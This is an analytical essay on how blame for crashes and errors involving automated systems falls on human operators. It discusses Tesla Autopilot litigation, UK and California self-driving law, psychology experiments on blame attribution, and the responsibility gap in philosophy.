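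So it was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible, and probation was a fairly lenient penalty for conduct that contributed to a death. The unfair part was how differently the law treated Uber. During the investigation, an unnamed Uber manager phoned the lead detective to say he was worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. He described the company as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". According to Wired, the call seemed to have little effect.

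The crash also had consequences for Uber and its other employees. Within ten days the company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an amount the daughter put in the low millions of dollars, and it later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. It also closed its Arizona operation and laid off nearly 300 people there, most of whom had done nothing wrong. But a month after Polk cleared the company, investors put a billion dollars into its self-driving division, and some employees were surprised that no leader had lost their job.

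The Paris appeal court's reasoning about causation in the Flight 447 case could also apply to Uber, whose poor supervision was dangerous because drivers might stop watching the road. French and American criminal law differ, and an Arizona jury might have acquitted the company. But no jury ever considered Uber's guilt, and the only criminal court that examined the crash judged only Vasquez's conduct.

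## Owners of partly automated cars, 2015–2026

Owners of partly automated cars do a job similar to the one Vasquez did for Uber, but without pay, training or a supervisor. These cars steer and brake themselves, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The best-known system is Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

### Tesla's turn signal and Google's retreat

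In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automated lane change by using the turn signal. Elish uses this as an example of a driver who is both superfluous and essential. The car could steer itself, but signalling would make the lane change the driver's decision. She also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, warning that year that the system was not yet good enough for drivers to "abdicate responsibility".

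Asking the driver to signal before the car changes lanes is not unfair in itself, because it gives the driver a reason to check the mirror and a chance to refuse. But after a few hundred uneventful lane changes, many drivers will probably signal without looking, and they will be just as responsible for the result as if they had looked.

Google instead stopped designing cars that would need a driver to take over suddenly. Its employees had slept and typed at the wheel in 2013, and it decided that it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem. This made the engineering harder, because a car without a human to fall back on has to handle every situation itself. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. Tesla had already been selling Autopilot for years, relying on its customers to supervise the software.

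### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, worked for a limousine service. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) wrote for the Associated Press that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash while using a partly automated system.

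Aziz Riad pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but in June 2023 a judge gave him probation. It lasted two years, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* lists the other conditions, including 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and a hospital and morgue programme. In December 2023 the court ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

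The driver deserves a good deal of blame. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, and a driver who was watching would have seen that the freeway had ended. Autopilot could not stop for red lights in 2019, so stopping was entirely his responsibility. Unlike the crew at Three Mile Island, he did not need to interpret instruments, and he could have slowed the car by pressing a pedal.

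But Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on streets with traffic lights that it could not respond to. The same engineer testified that Aziz Riad had a hand on the steering wheel. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention mainly by sensing their hands on the wheel, so nothing may have triggered a warning. In December 2023, six months after his sentence, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to keep drivers attentive. According to Fortune (2023), the recall followed a two-year federal investigation of crashes involving Autopilot. The recall shows that the weakness extended well beyond one inattentive driver, though it does not prove that a better system would have prevented this crash.

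Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, and the plea meant that no jury heard the case. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning that drivers could not rely on such systems and might face prosecution. The warning was reasonable, but it gave carmakers little reason to change anything.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road near Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed flashing lights and a stop sign, went straight through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped to look at the stars and were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

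McGee admitted fault and settled separately with the plaintiffs. Their claim against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami, which on 1 August 2025 found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla therefore owed 33 per cent of the compensatory damages. The jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages set by the jury | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
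| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | – | – | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | – | – | About $243 million |

The large total makes it easy to forget that the jury gave the driver twice as much of the fault as the company.

The plaintiffs argued that the car's design had three defects. Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, although the company could have restricted it by location (geofencing). It monitored drivers by detecting their hands on the wheel instead of using a camera. And its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane, so it would not stop for a vehicle parked beyond the end of the road. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Their lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name Autopilot misled people. WLRN's *Miami jury orders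 Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) quotes McGee's testimony that he had "trusted the technology too much" and expected the car to warn him and brake if it saw something ahead.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Its best evidence was that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The company argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was doing that. McGee had also driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and he agreed that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

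McGee's use of the accelerator badly weakens the complaint about braking, but it matters less to the other two complaints. If Autopilot had refused to work on Card Sound Road, McGee would have known that he was steering, and he might have left the phone on the floor. A camera might have caught him looking down. Tesla called this speculation, and nobody can prove what a distracted man would have done in a different car. But McGee said he looked away because he trusted the system, which gave the jury a reasonable basis for connecting the design to the crash.

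Tesla also pointed out that the plaintiffs' experts had not named a comparable car from 2019 with all of these features. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, had already dealt with two of the three complaints. It worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. One competitor's use of these features didn't make them standard in the industry, but it showed that they were practical.

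The judge, Beth Bloom, denied Tesla's motion on 19 February 2026. In her view, the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla filed a notice of appeal on 16 March with the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, according to its quarterly report (Tesla, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

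The amount is also in dispute. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to a multiple of the compensatory damages. Tesla applies the multiple only to its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total bill to about $172 million. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the plaintiffs apply it to the full compensatory damages, which would leave the $243 million intact. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

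The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, makes the wider case against holding manufacturers liable. It argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more, and that companies will respond by offering fewer. It also points out that the missing features carry risks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

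The point about false braking is fair, and Uber had the same worry in Tempe. The argument about innovation is less convincing because liability also affects which innovations companies choose. If drivers always take the blame, a carmaker has less reason to pay for a camera that keeps them attentive. Tesla began monitoring drivers with cameras inside its cars in 2021, two years after the crash, though Florida law requires a product to be judged by the knowledge available when it was made.

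Juries may still blame drivers despite the Miami verdict against Tesla in *Benavides*. Many similar cases against the company ended in dismissal or settlement, and in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared it. Marquette Law School notes that the driver in that earlier case had been drinking and that the claim came from the driver's side, whereas *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. This difference probably matters a great deal, because jurors can blame a careless driver and still want a bystander's family to be paid, but they have less reason to find against the company when the careless driver is suing. Marquette Law School's blog post *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggested that the company's "blame the driver" strategy might no longer work with juries, but the verdict is better evidence of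 this for claims by bystanders than for claims by owners.

Sometimes the driver is the main cause. In a more recent crash in Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. That finding rules out Autopilot driving into the house on its own, but it doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

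### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash and may still be overturned on appeal. Legislators can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding in advance who counts as the driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does so for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. To be authorised, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. A car like McGee's would not qualify because its driver has to watch the road, so owners of partly automated cars get no protection from the Act and still count as drivers.

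In an authorised car that may need a human to take over, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user in charge" once the self-driving feature is on. While the car drives itself, the user in charge does not commit an offence because of how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The user must still be fit and licensed to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance, the car's condition and whether children are wearing seat belts.

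The protection ends when the user takes control. It can also end after a "transition demand", in which the car tells the user to take over. The user has a set period to respond and stays protected during it, because the car must keep driving itself. After that, the user is responsible again, even if they have not taken over. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond, for example by stopping.

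The Act improves considerably on the autopilot rules that Elish criticised. A pilot has to fly the aircraft as soon as the autopilot disconnects, ready or not, whereas a user in charge gets a warning and some time to respond, and the car must be designed to handle a user who does not react. But the Act does not set the length of the warning period, and the handoff problem will remain if it is too short. Someone who has been reading for an hour may touch the wheel when told to, and so become legally responsible, before they understand what is happening on the road.

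The Act moves responsibility for the driving to a company known as the authorised self-driving entity, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct a problem or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding or falsifying safety information is a crime, for which senior managers can also be liable. For journeys with no user in charge, such as driverless taxi rides, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. Under a separate law from 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to prove a defect to be paid.

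The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself. This addresses Schreiber's complaint about the name Autopilot. In November 2026 Tesla renamed its "Full Self-Driving" system in Europe "Tesla Assisted Driving", which describes the driver's job much more accurately. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) connects the change with the company's efforts to win approval in the EU and Britain.

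The Act became law in May 2024, but no owner in Britain can yet claim the protection it gives a user in charge. The government cannot authorise cars under the scheme until it publishes a final statement of safety principles, the standard by which it will judge whether a car is safe enough. That statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government says it aims to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

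### Who gets the ticket in California

California had driverless taxis on its streets before it had a clear way to ticket them. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has filled part of this gap since July 2026. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit to operate.

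California and Britain both hold the company responsible for the driving, not the person in the car. California's notice is the weaker tool for a single offence, but it may work well for repeated ones. A fine of a few hundred dollars would not matter to a large company, but the company could lose the right to operate if it received many notices about the same mistake. Neither law does much for Aziz Riad or McGee, because their cars still needed a driver.

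### When nobody sits at the wheel

Taking the driver out of the car removes the nearest person to blame, but other people can still be blamed. Google blamed human drivers for all but one of its test cars' accidents, including the rear-end collisions that Elish discusses. (Elish's sentence about these collisions is garbled and at one point describes the Google car as causing them.) The exception came in February 2016, when a Google car pulled out at about 2 mph to get around some sandbags and hit the side of a bus. The car and its test driver had both predicted that the bus would let the car in. Google accepted some responsibility.

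It is usually reasonable to blame the driver behind for a single rear-end collision. But if one company's cars were hit from behind much more often than ordinary cars in the same traffic, their design would be contributing to the collisions, even if every driver behind was legally at fault. Elish suggests that the Google cars' unexpected caution played a part, but she does not compare the collision rates, which would be necessary to test this. She acknowledges that rear-end collisions may simply be common on the stop-and-go streets where Google tested the cars.

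Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, took most of the blame for a much worse crash in San Francisco in October 2023, although a human driver was plainly at fault. The driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted filing a false report that left out the dragging. Cruise could fairly have blamed the driver for the first impact, but not for the dragging or the report.

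Waymo's driverless cars also depend on remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, who answer queries when the software cannot determine what to do. The company told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that these workers give guidance and do not drive the cars. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to federal investigators, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were out.

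The worker made a clear mistake and partly caused what followed. But Waymo's system sent the question, limited what the worker could see and let one answer determine whether the car obeyed the law. A remote worker in that position has less control than Vasquez, who could at least look out of the windscreen and brake. The investigators examined Waymo and its cars rather than the worker, which seems right, but nobody had been hurt. It is much less certain that a company would protect a remote worker in the same way after a death.

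When Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor each ride. This safety monitor could tell the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them. A monitor who looked away would deserve some blame, as Vasquez did, but one who watched closely and still could not prevent a crash would fit Elish's description better than any car driver courts have judged so far.

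## Experiments on who gets blamed, 2018–2026

Elish argued from a few accidents whose operators had behaved very differently from one another, so it is hard to tell whether people blamed them because a machine was involved or because of what they had done. Psychologists can separate these explanations with vignettes, short invented stories that differ in only a few details. Each participant typically reads one version and says who is to blame.

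### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used stories about a car with two drivers. The main driver controls the car, while the backup watches and can override the main driver's decisions. Either could be a human or a machine. A machine with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot. In one study, run in September 2017, 786 Americans each read about one of the four pairings. They were recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

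The stories take place on a two-lane mountain road. In what the researchers called a missed intervention, the car rounds a bend, a man is walking in its lane, and the brakes fail. The main driver could swerve into the other lane, which is empty, but stays on course. The backup could override the main driver but doesn't, and the car kills the man. Both drivers have made a mistake. In a bad intervention, the man is walking in the other lane. The main driver rightly stays on course, but the backup takes over and swerves into him, so only the backup has made a mistake.

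Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, on scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had intervened. The combined score was 84 for a machine that overrode a human and 87 for a human who overrode a machine, so participants were willing to blame a machine.

After a missed intervention, the scores were less even:

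| Main driver | Backup | Main driver's score | Backup's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The human's score hardly depended on the partner, but the machine's score fell by 11 to 15 points when it shared the car with a human. Another study compared these cars with cars with only one driver. A machine or a human driving alone scored 76. When they shared control, the machine's score fell to 60 as main driver and 49 as backup, while the human's stayed at 70 or above.

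This differs somewhat from the pattern Elish described, in which operators absorb blame that belongs elsewhere. The human in these stories got no more blame than he would have for driving alone, while the machine got less. This alone does not show that participants treated the human unfairly. The scores did not have to add up to 100, and the points the machine lost did not go to anyone else. Participants may have seen the machine as more of a tool once there was a person to answer for it. The researchers left the reason open, though they found that people rated the human and the machine as equally competent.

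The stories also give the human much more control than most operators have. He "decided to not override", which suggests that he saw the danger and had time to think about it. Someone who chooses not to intervene in those circumstances deserves a good deal of blame. Because the stories leave out the handoff problem, they cannot show whether people blame operators less because of it.

The case where both drivers make a mistake still matters most for partly automated cars, because when the machine's mistake leads to a crash, the human has usually failed to correct it. The Uber crash in Tempe was such a case. People also have the most room to disagree about these cases, because they have to decide how much each mistake counts, whereas after a bad intervention it is obvious who went wrong.

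One of the team's less noticed results looks more like misplaced blame. When a fully automated car swerved into the man, its passenger scored 30, although the passenger had only got into the car and had no way to override it. Part of that score may reflect some people's tendency to avoid the bottom of any scale, since the maker of an ordinary car scored 18 when its human driver swerved into him.

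### How large is the difference?

The difference in blame between human and machine was much smaller in some later tests. A third study changed the stories so that the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. In the 2018 version of the paper, the researchers found no reliable difference in these stories. For the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Awad and Levine (2020) and their co-authors left out the answers about the car's programmer and used a simpler analysis. They then found that the human got 3.6 points more blame, but this result is not very secure because it depends on those choices.

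They also added two studies with stories that looked like newspaper articles, covering only missed interventions. Among 375 people from Mechanical Turk, the human got about 11 points more blame than the machine, compared with 17 in the 2017 study. Among 2,000 people whom the polling company YouGov selected to represent the American population, the gap was only 2.6 points.

Awad and Levine describe the finding as replicated, which is true statistically, and 82 per cent of the demographic groups they examined blamed the human more. But the gap was tiny, at 2.6 points on a scale of 100. The two newspaper-style studies used the same materials, so the gap probably shrank because the participants were different. The best available sample suggests that Americans blame the human and the machine almost equally when both make a mistake.

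### Drivers who could do little to avoid the crash

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing whether people blame operators unfairly, because its scenario included the handoff problem. A partly automated car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes.

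The researchers wrote five versions and gave each to fifty people. In one, the driver was paying full attention. In the others, the driver was looking for a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. The driver chose to look at the podcasts or the news, but did not choose to daydream. Participants rated how aware the driver was and how able to take control and avoid the crash. They also rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were.

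Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones and recognised that less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. They still gave distracted drivers about ten points more blame, and whether the drivers had chosen the distraction made no reliable difference. They blamed the driver about 65 points more than the car and about 56 points more than the manufacturer. Neither the car nor the manufacturer got a larger share of the blame when the driver was less able to respond.

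It is reasonable not to reduce the blame on a driver who was reading the news, because he made himself less able to respond, much as a drunk driver does. The daydreaming driver is a better test because of the limits on human vigilance that Bainbridge described. Participants who saw daydreaming as ordinary carelessness would have blamed both drivers equally.

Of all the results from these experiments, the one for the attentive driver comes closest to reproducing a moral crumple zone. This driver did exactly what the job required and got no useful warning, but still received far more blame than the company that had designed the car to hand over control without notice.

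Beckers and colleagues go further and argue that responsibility should be no greater than the ability to avoid the crash. They plot the two ratings against each other and find that blame is often too high by that standard. The comparison is shaky because the ratings measure different things, so 60 points of ability can't be equated with 60 points of responsibility. They also asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who gave the driver 80 points may have meant only that taking over was the driver's job, which is true however hard it is to do.

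Their evidence that people ignore ability is stronger. They estimate that participants who rated a driver ten points less able to avoid the crash would reduce the driver's blame by at most about two points. But each participant read only one story, and someone who compared the attentive driver with the one reading the news might well have judged them more differently.

### When an AI takes blame from a person

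Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found blame shifting from a person to an AI system instead. They asked students to chat by text with a stranger and agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either agreeing readily or objecting until time ran out. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, an app that suggested replies written by AI. The students then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility for the outcome.

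When the conversation failed, students gave the partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility on WhatsApp and 64 per cent on Allo. The share they gave themselves hardly changed, so the AI received the remaining 16 per cent or so on average, though a few students account for much of that. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI almost no responsibility. The researchers had expected the AI's presence to increase the blame on the partner.

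The partner never used a suggested reply, so nothing the partner wrote justified giving the AI even this share of the blame. In that respect the AI was closer to a scapegoat than to a crumple zone. But the design exaggerates the effect, because only the students who used Allo could choose "AI" as an answer, and people who see a third option will often assign it some blame. The students also trusted the uncooperative partner more on Allo than on WhatsApp, which this flaw does not explain as easily. Only 24 conversations in each group failed, so neither result is very precise.

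One possible explanation is that an AI weakens the connection between people and what they appear to have done. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues showed 399 people messages with and without a label saying that AI had helped write them. Senders of thanks and apologies seemed less warm if the message had the label, but senders of boasts and accusations did not. Readers apparently treated a labelled message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. The uncooperative partner may have benefited in the same way, because the students could not tell which of the partner's messages came from the AI.

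The lifeboat partner also differed from an operator because nobody had told the partner to supervise the AI or correct its mistakes. A safety driver has that duty, so people can blame her for the machine's actions as well as her own.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, varied how much a human reviewer could do about an AI's mistake. They gave 300 adults a story about a legal recommendation that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only searches and organises documents, and the reviewer makes the recommendation. In another, the AI writes the recommendation, but the reviewer can inspect the evidence and change it. In the third, the AI does most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checks for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

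| The AI's part in the recommendation | Human's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Organises the documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Writes a draft that the reviewer can change | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

These participants adjusted blame to how much control the person had, unlike those who read about the crash. This is most likely because the story made clear how little the reviewer was supposed to do. The driver in the other study had a steering wheel and an explicit duty to take over, which may have mattered more than whether the driver could realistically do so. If that is right, operators are most at risk of undeserved blame when they have full authority on paper but little control in practice, which is close to Elish's own description.

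Liu and Li changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes shifted the blame. Their records also do not show exactly how the software assigned people to the stories, or why 18 candidates dropped out of the sample. Even in the version where the AI did most of the work, the human scored close to the middle of the scale.

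### Doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice

Drivers are usually blamed for failing to override a machine, but a doctor can also be blamed for overriding one. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher score meaning less risk of liability.

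Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while American malpractice cases usually go to lay juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
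|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The later paper prints the German doctors' score for accepting the high dose as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it. For the high dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's agreement therefore raised a doctor's score by about 1.2 points at either dose, which protected doctors who followed its advice even when that advice was harmful.

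Among Americans in 2023, the AI's agreement made a difference of only about 0.4 points. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the protection had shrunk by about two-thirds. People may have seen more of AI's mistakes by then, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. German doctors were more lenient than the public in every version. They rated accepting the high dose as highly as accepting the standard one, although the high dose was far from normal practice.

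Neither team asked about the hospital that had installed the AI or the company that had made it. Participants who blamed the doctor less may have blamed the hospital or the company more, or they may have assigned less blame overall.

Michael Bernstein, an associate professor of radiology at Brown University, and his colleagues studied what happens when an AI detects something a doctor has missed. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, a missed abnormality in the chest delays treatment and the patient dies.

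In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Some of that damage is fair. If software found the bleed, it was visible on the scan, and a competent radiologist might have been expected to see it. But if the AI also flags many healthy scans, a radiologist has good reason to overrule it, and will sometimes be wrong. Bernstein suspects that jurors don't consider false alarms because they assume that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

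Some participants also learned the AI's error rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this softened their judgement of radiologists whom the AI had contradicted. When the AI had missed the bleed, knowing how often a scan it calls normal is in fact abnormal also reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient, from half to a third. A sentence or two of statistics had about as much influence as the AI's verdict, which suggests that these judgements are not very firmly held.

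In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the team gave 282 people a similar case in which the AI flags an abnormality and the radiologist calls the scan normal. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient's outcome was the same in both versions. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for visible care, which is sensible up to a point, but how many readings a radiologist has time for often depends on the employer.

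These results give doctors a reason to defer to an AI even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Radiology Business that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A doctor who expects to face a jury might defer to the AI deliberately, although researchers usually treat automation bias as a failure of attention or judgement. Deliberate deference would defeat the purpose of having a doctor check the AI.

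### What short stories can predict

Across these experiments, people mostly blame the human when they think the human had the power and duty to prevent the harm, even if using that power was unrealistic. Doctors who overrule an AI and turn out to be wrong are in a similar position. People blame the machine when it alone made the mistake, or when the human officially had little say. They can also shift a little blame from a person to the machine, as the students did.

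Much less evidence exists about blame for companies. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a carmaker about as much as the car itself, and participants in the Dutch study blamed both much less than the driver. None of these experiments measured blame for an employer, such as a company that removes a second safety driver or an airline that trains its pilots badly. The evidence is therefore thinnest on Elish's central worry, that blaming the operator protects the organisations behind the machine. The experiments also did not test an AI agent that carries out a long task on its own.

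The experiments are also a poor guide to press coverage, because journalists choose which facts readers see. Awad and Levine argue that reactions to real crashes support their findings. Their best example is the first fatal Autopilot crash, in May 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. The anecdote is telling, but they chose it because it fitted their findings, and Elish's cases have the same weakness.

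*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, a larger source, covers press reports from 2015 to 2025. Distracted driving made up 28.7 per cent of the contributing factors in reports about cars with some automation, compared with 9.8 per cent for other motor vehicles. Speeding and fatigue also appeared more often. Reporters may be too quick to blame these drivers, or automation may make drivers less attentive, and the figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

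Verdicts in car cases are easier to compare with the experiments. Awad and Levine expected juries to be lenient with manufacturers when both driver and car had made mistakes, so they proposed national safety rules. In their YouGov study, a car acting as main driver scored about 66 and its human backup about 70, which would split the blame almost evenly. The Miami jury in *Benavides* assigned the driver 67 per cent of the fault, more than these scores suggest. But it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which the experiments could not measure.

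A single case proves little, and the driver in Miami had been reaching for his phone, unlike the driver in the stories. Still, it shows how much a trial adds. Jurors hear experts from both sides, learn what the company knew, argue with one another and have to apply the law, whereas most participants in the experiments answered alone after reading a page or less. AJMC (2026) likewise notes that the radiology follow-up cannot predict what would happen in a real case.

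The experiments are useful to lawyers and employers as a guide to what might change a juror's mind. A lawyer defending a radiologist should try to tell the jury how often the AI is wrong. A lawyer defending a driver has a harder task, since participants in the Dutch study blamed the driver even though they understood that the driver could do little.

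## Wrong person or nobody: what operators deserve, 2004–2026

People in these experiments mostly blamed the human. Whether they were wrong depends on who deserves the blame, and Elish does not offer a view on that. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody to blame. Others think that operators who accept a role should answer for what happens in it. Elish's argument implies that somebody is to blame but the public picks the wrong person.

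An invented case helps to compare these views. A container port uses driverless trucks. Before a truck moves, software checks the route and displays "go" or "hold". If it displays "go", a human monitor has two seconds to press a button that keeps the truck in place. The software is right 99 per cent of the time, so in a shift of 1,000 decisions it makes about ten mistakes. One evening it displays "go" while a docker is standing in the way. The monitor does not press the button, and the truck kills the docker.

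### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced that term for cases in which an automated system does harm and no human seems to deserve blame. He started from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. A manual tells the operator how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, nobody would blame the technician or anyone else.

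Matthias thought that learning machines would make such cases common. In one of his examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes to improve. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody can supervise sixteen lifts in real time. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists him among the "fatalists", who think the gap is impossible to close. That is a little unfair, since he ended by asking for changes in moral practice and law to deal with the gap.

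Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) drew a stricter conclusion about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The more the aircraft's decisions are its own, he argued, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. But he held that in a just war someone must be justly responsible for the deaths, so armies should not use such weapons. Sparrow accepted that having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected the pace of battle to force that human out of the decision.

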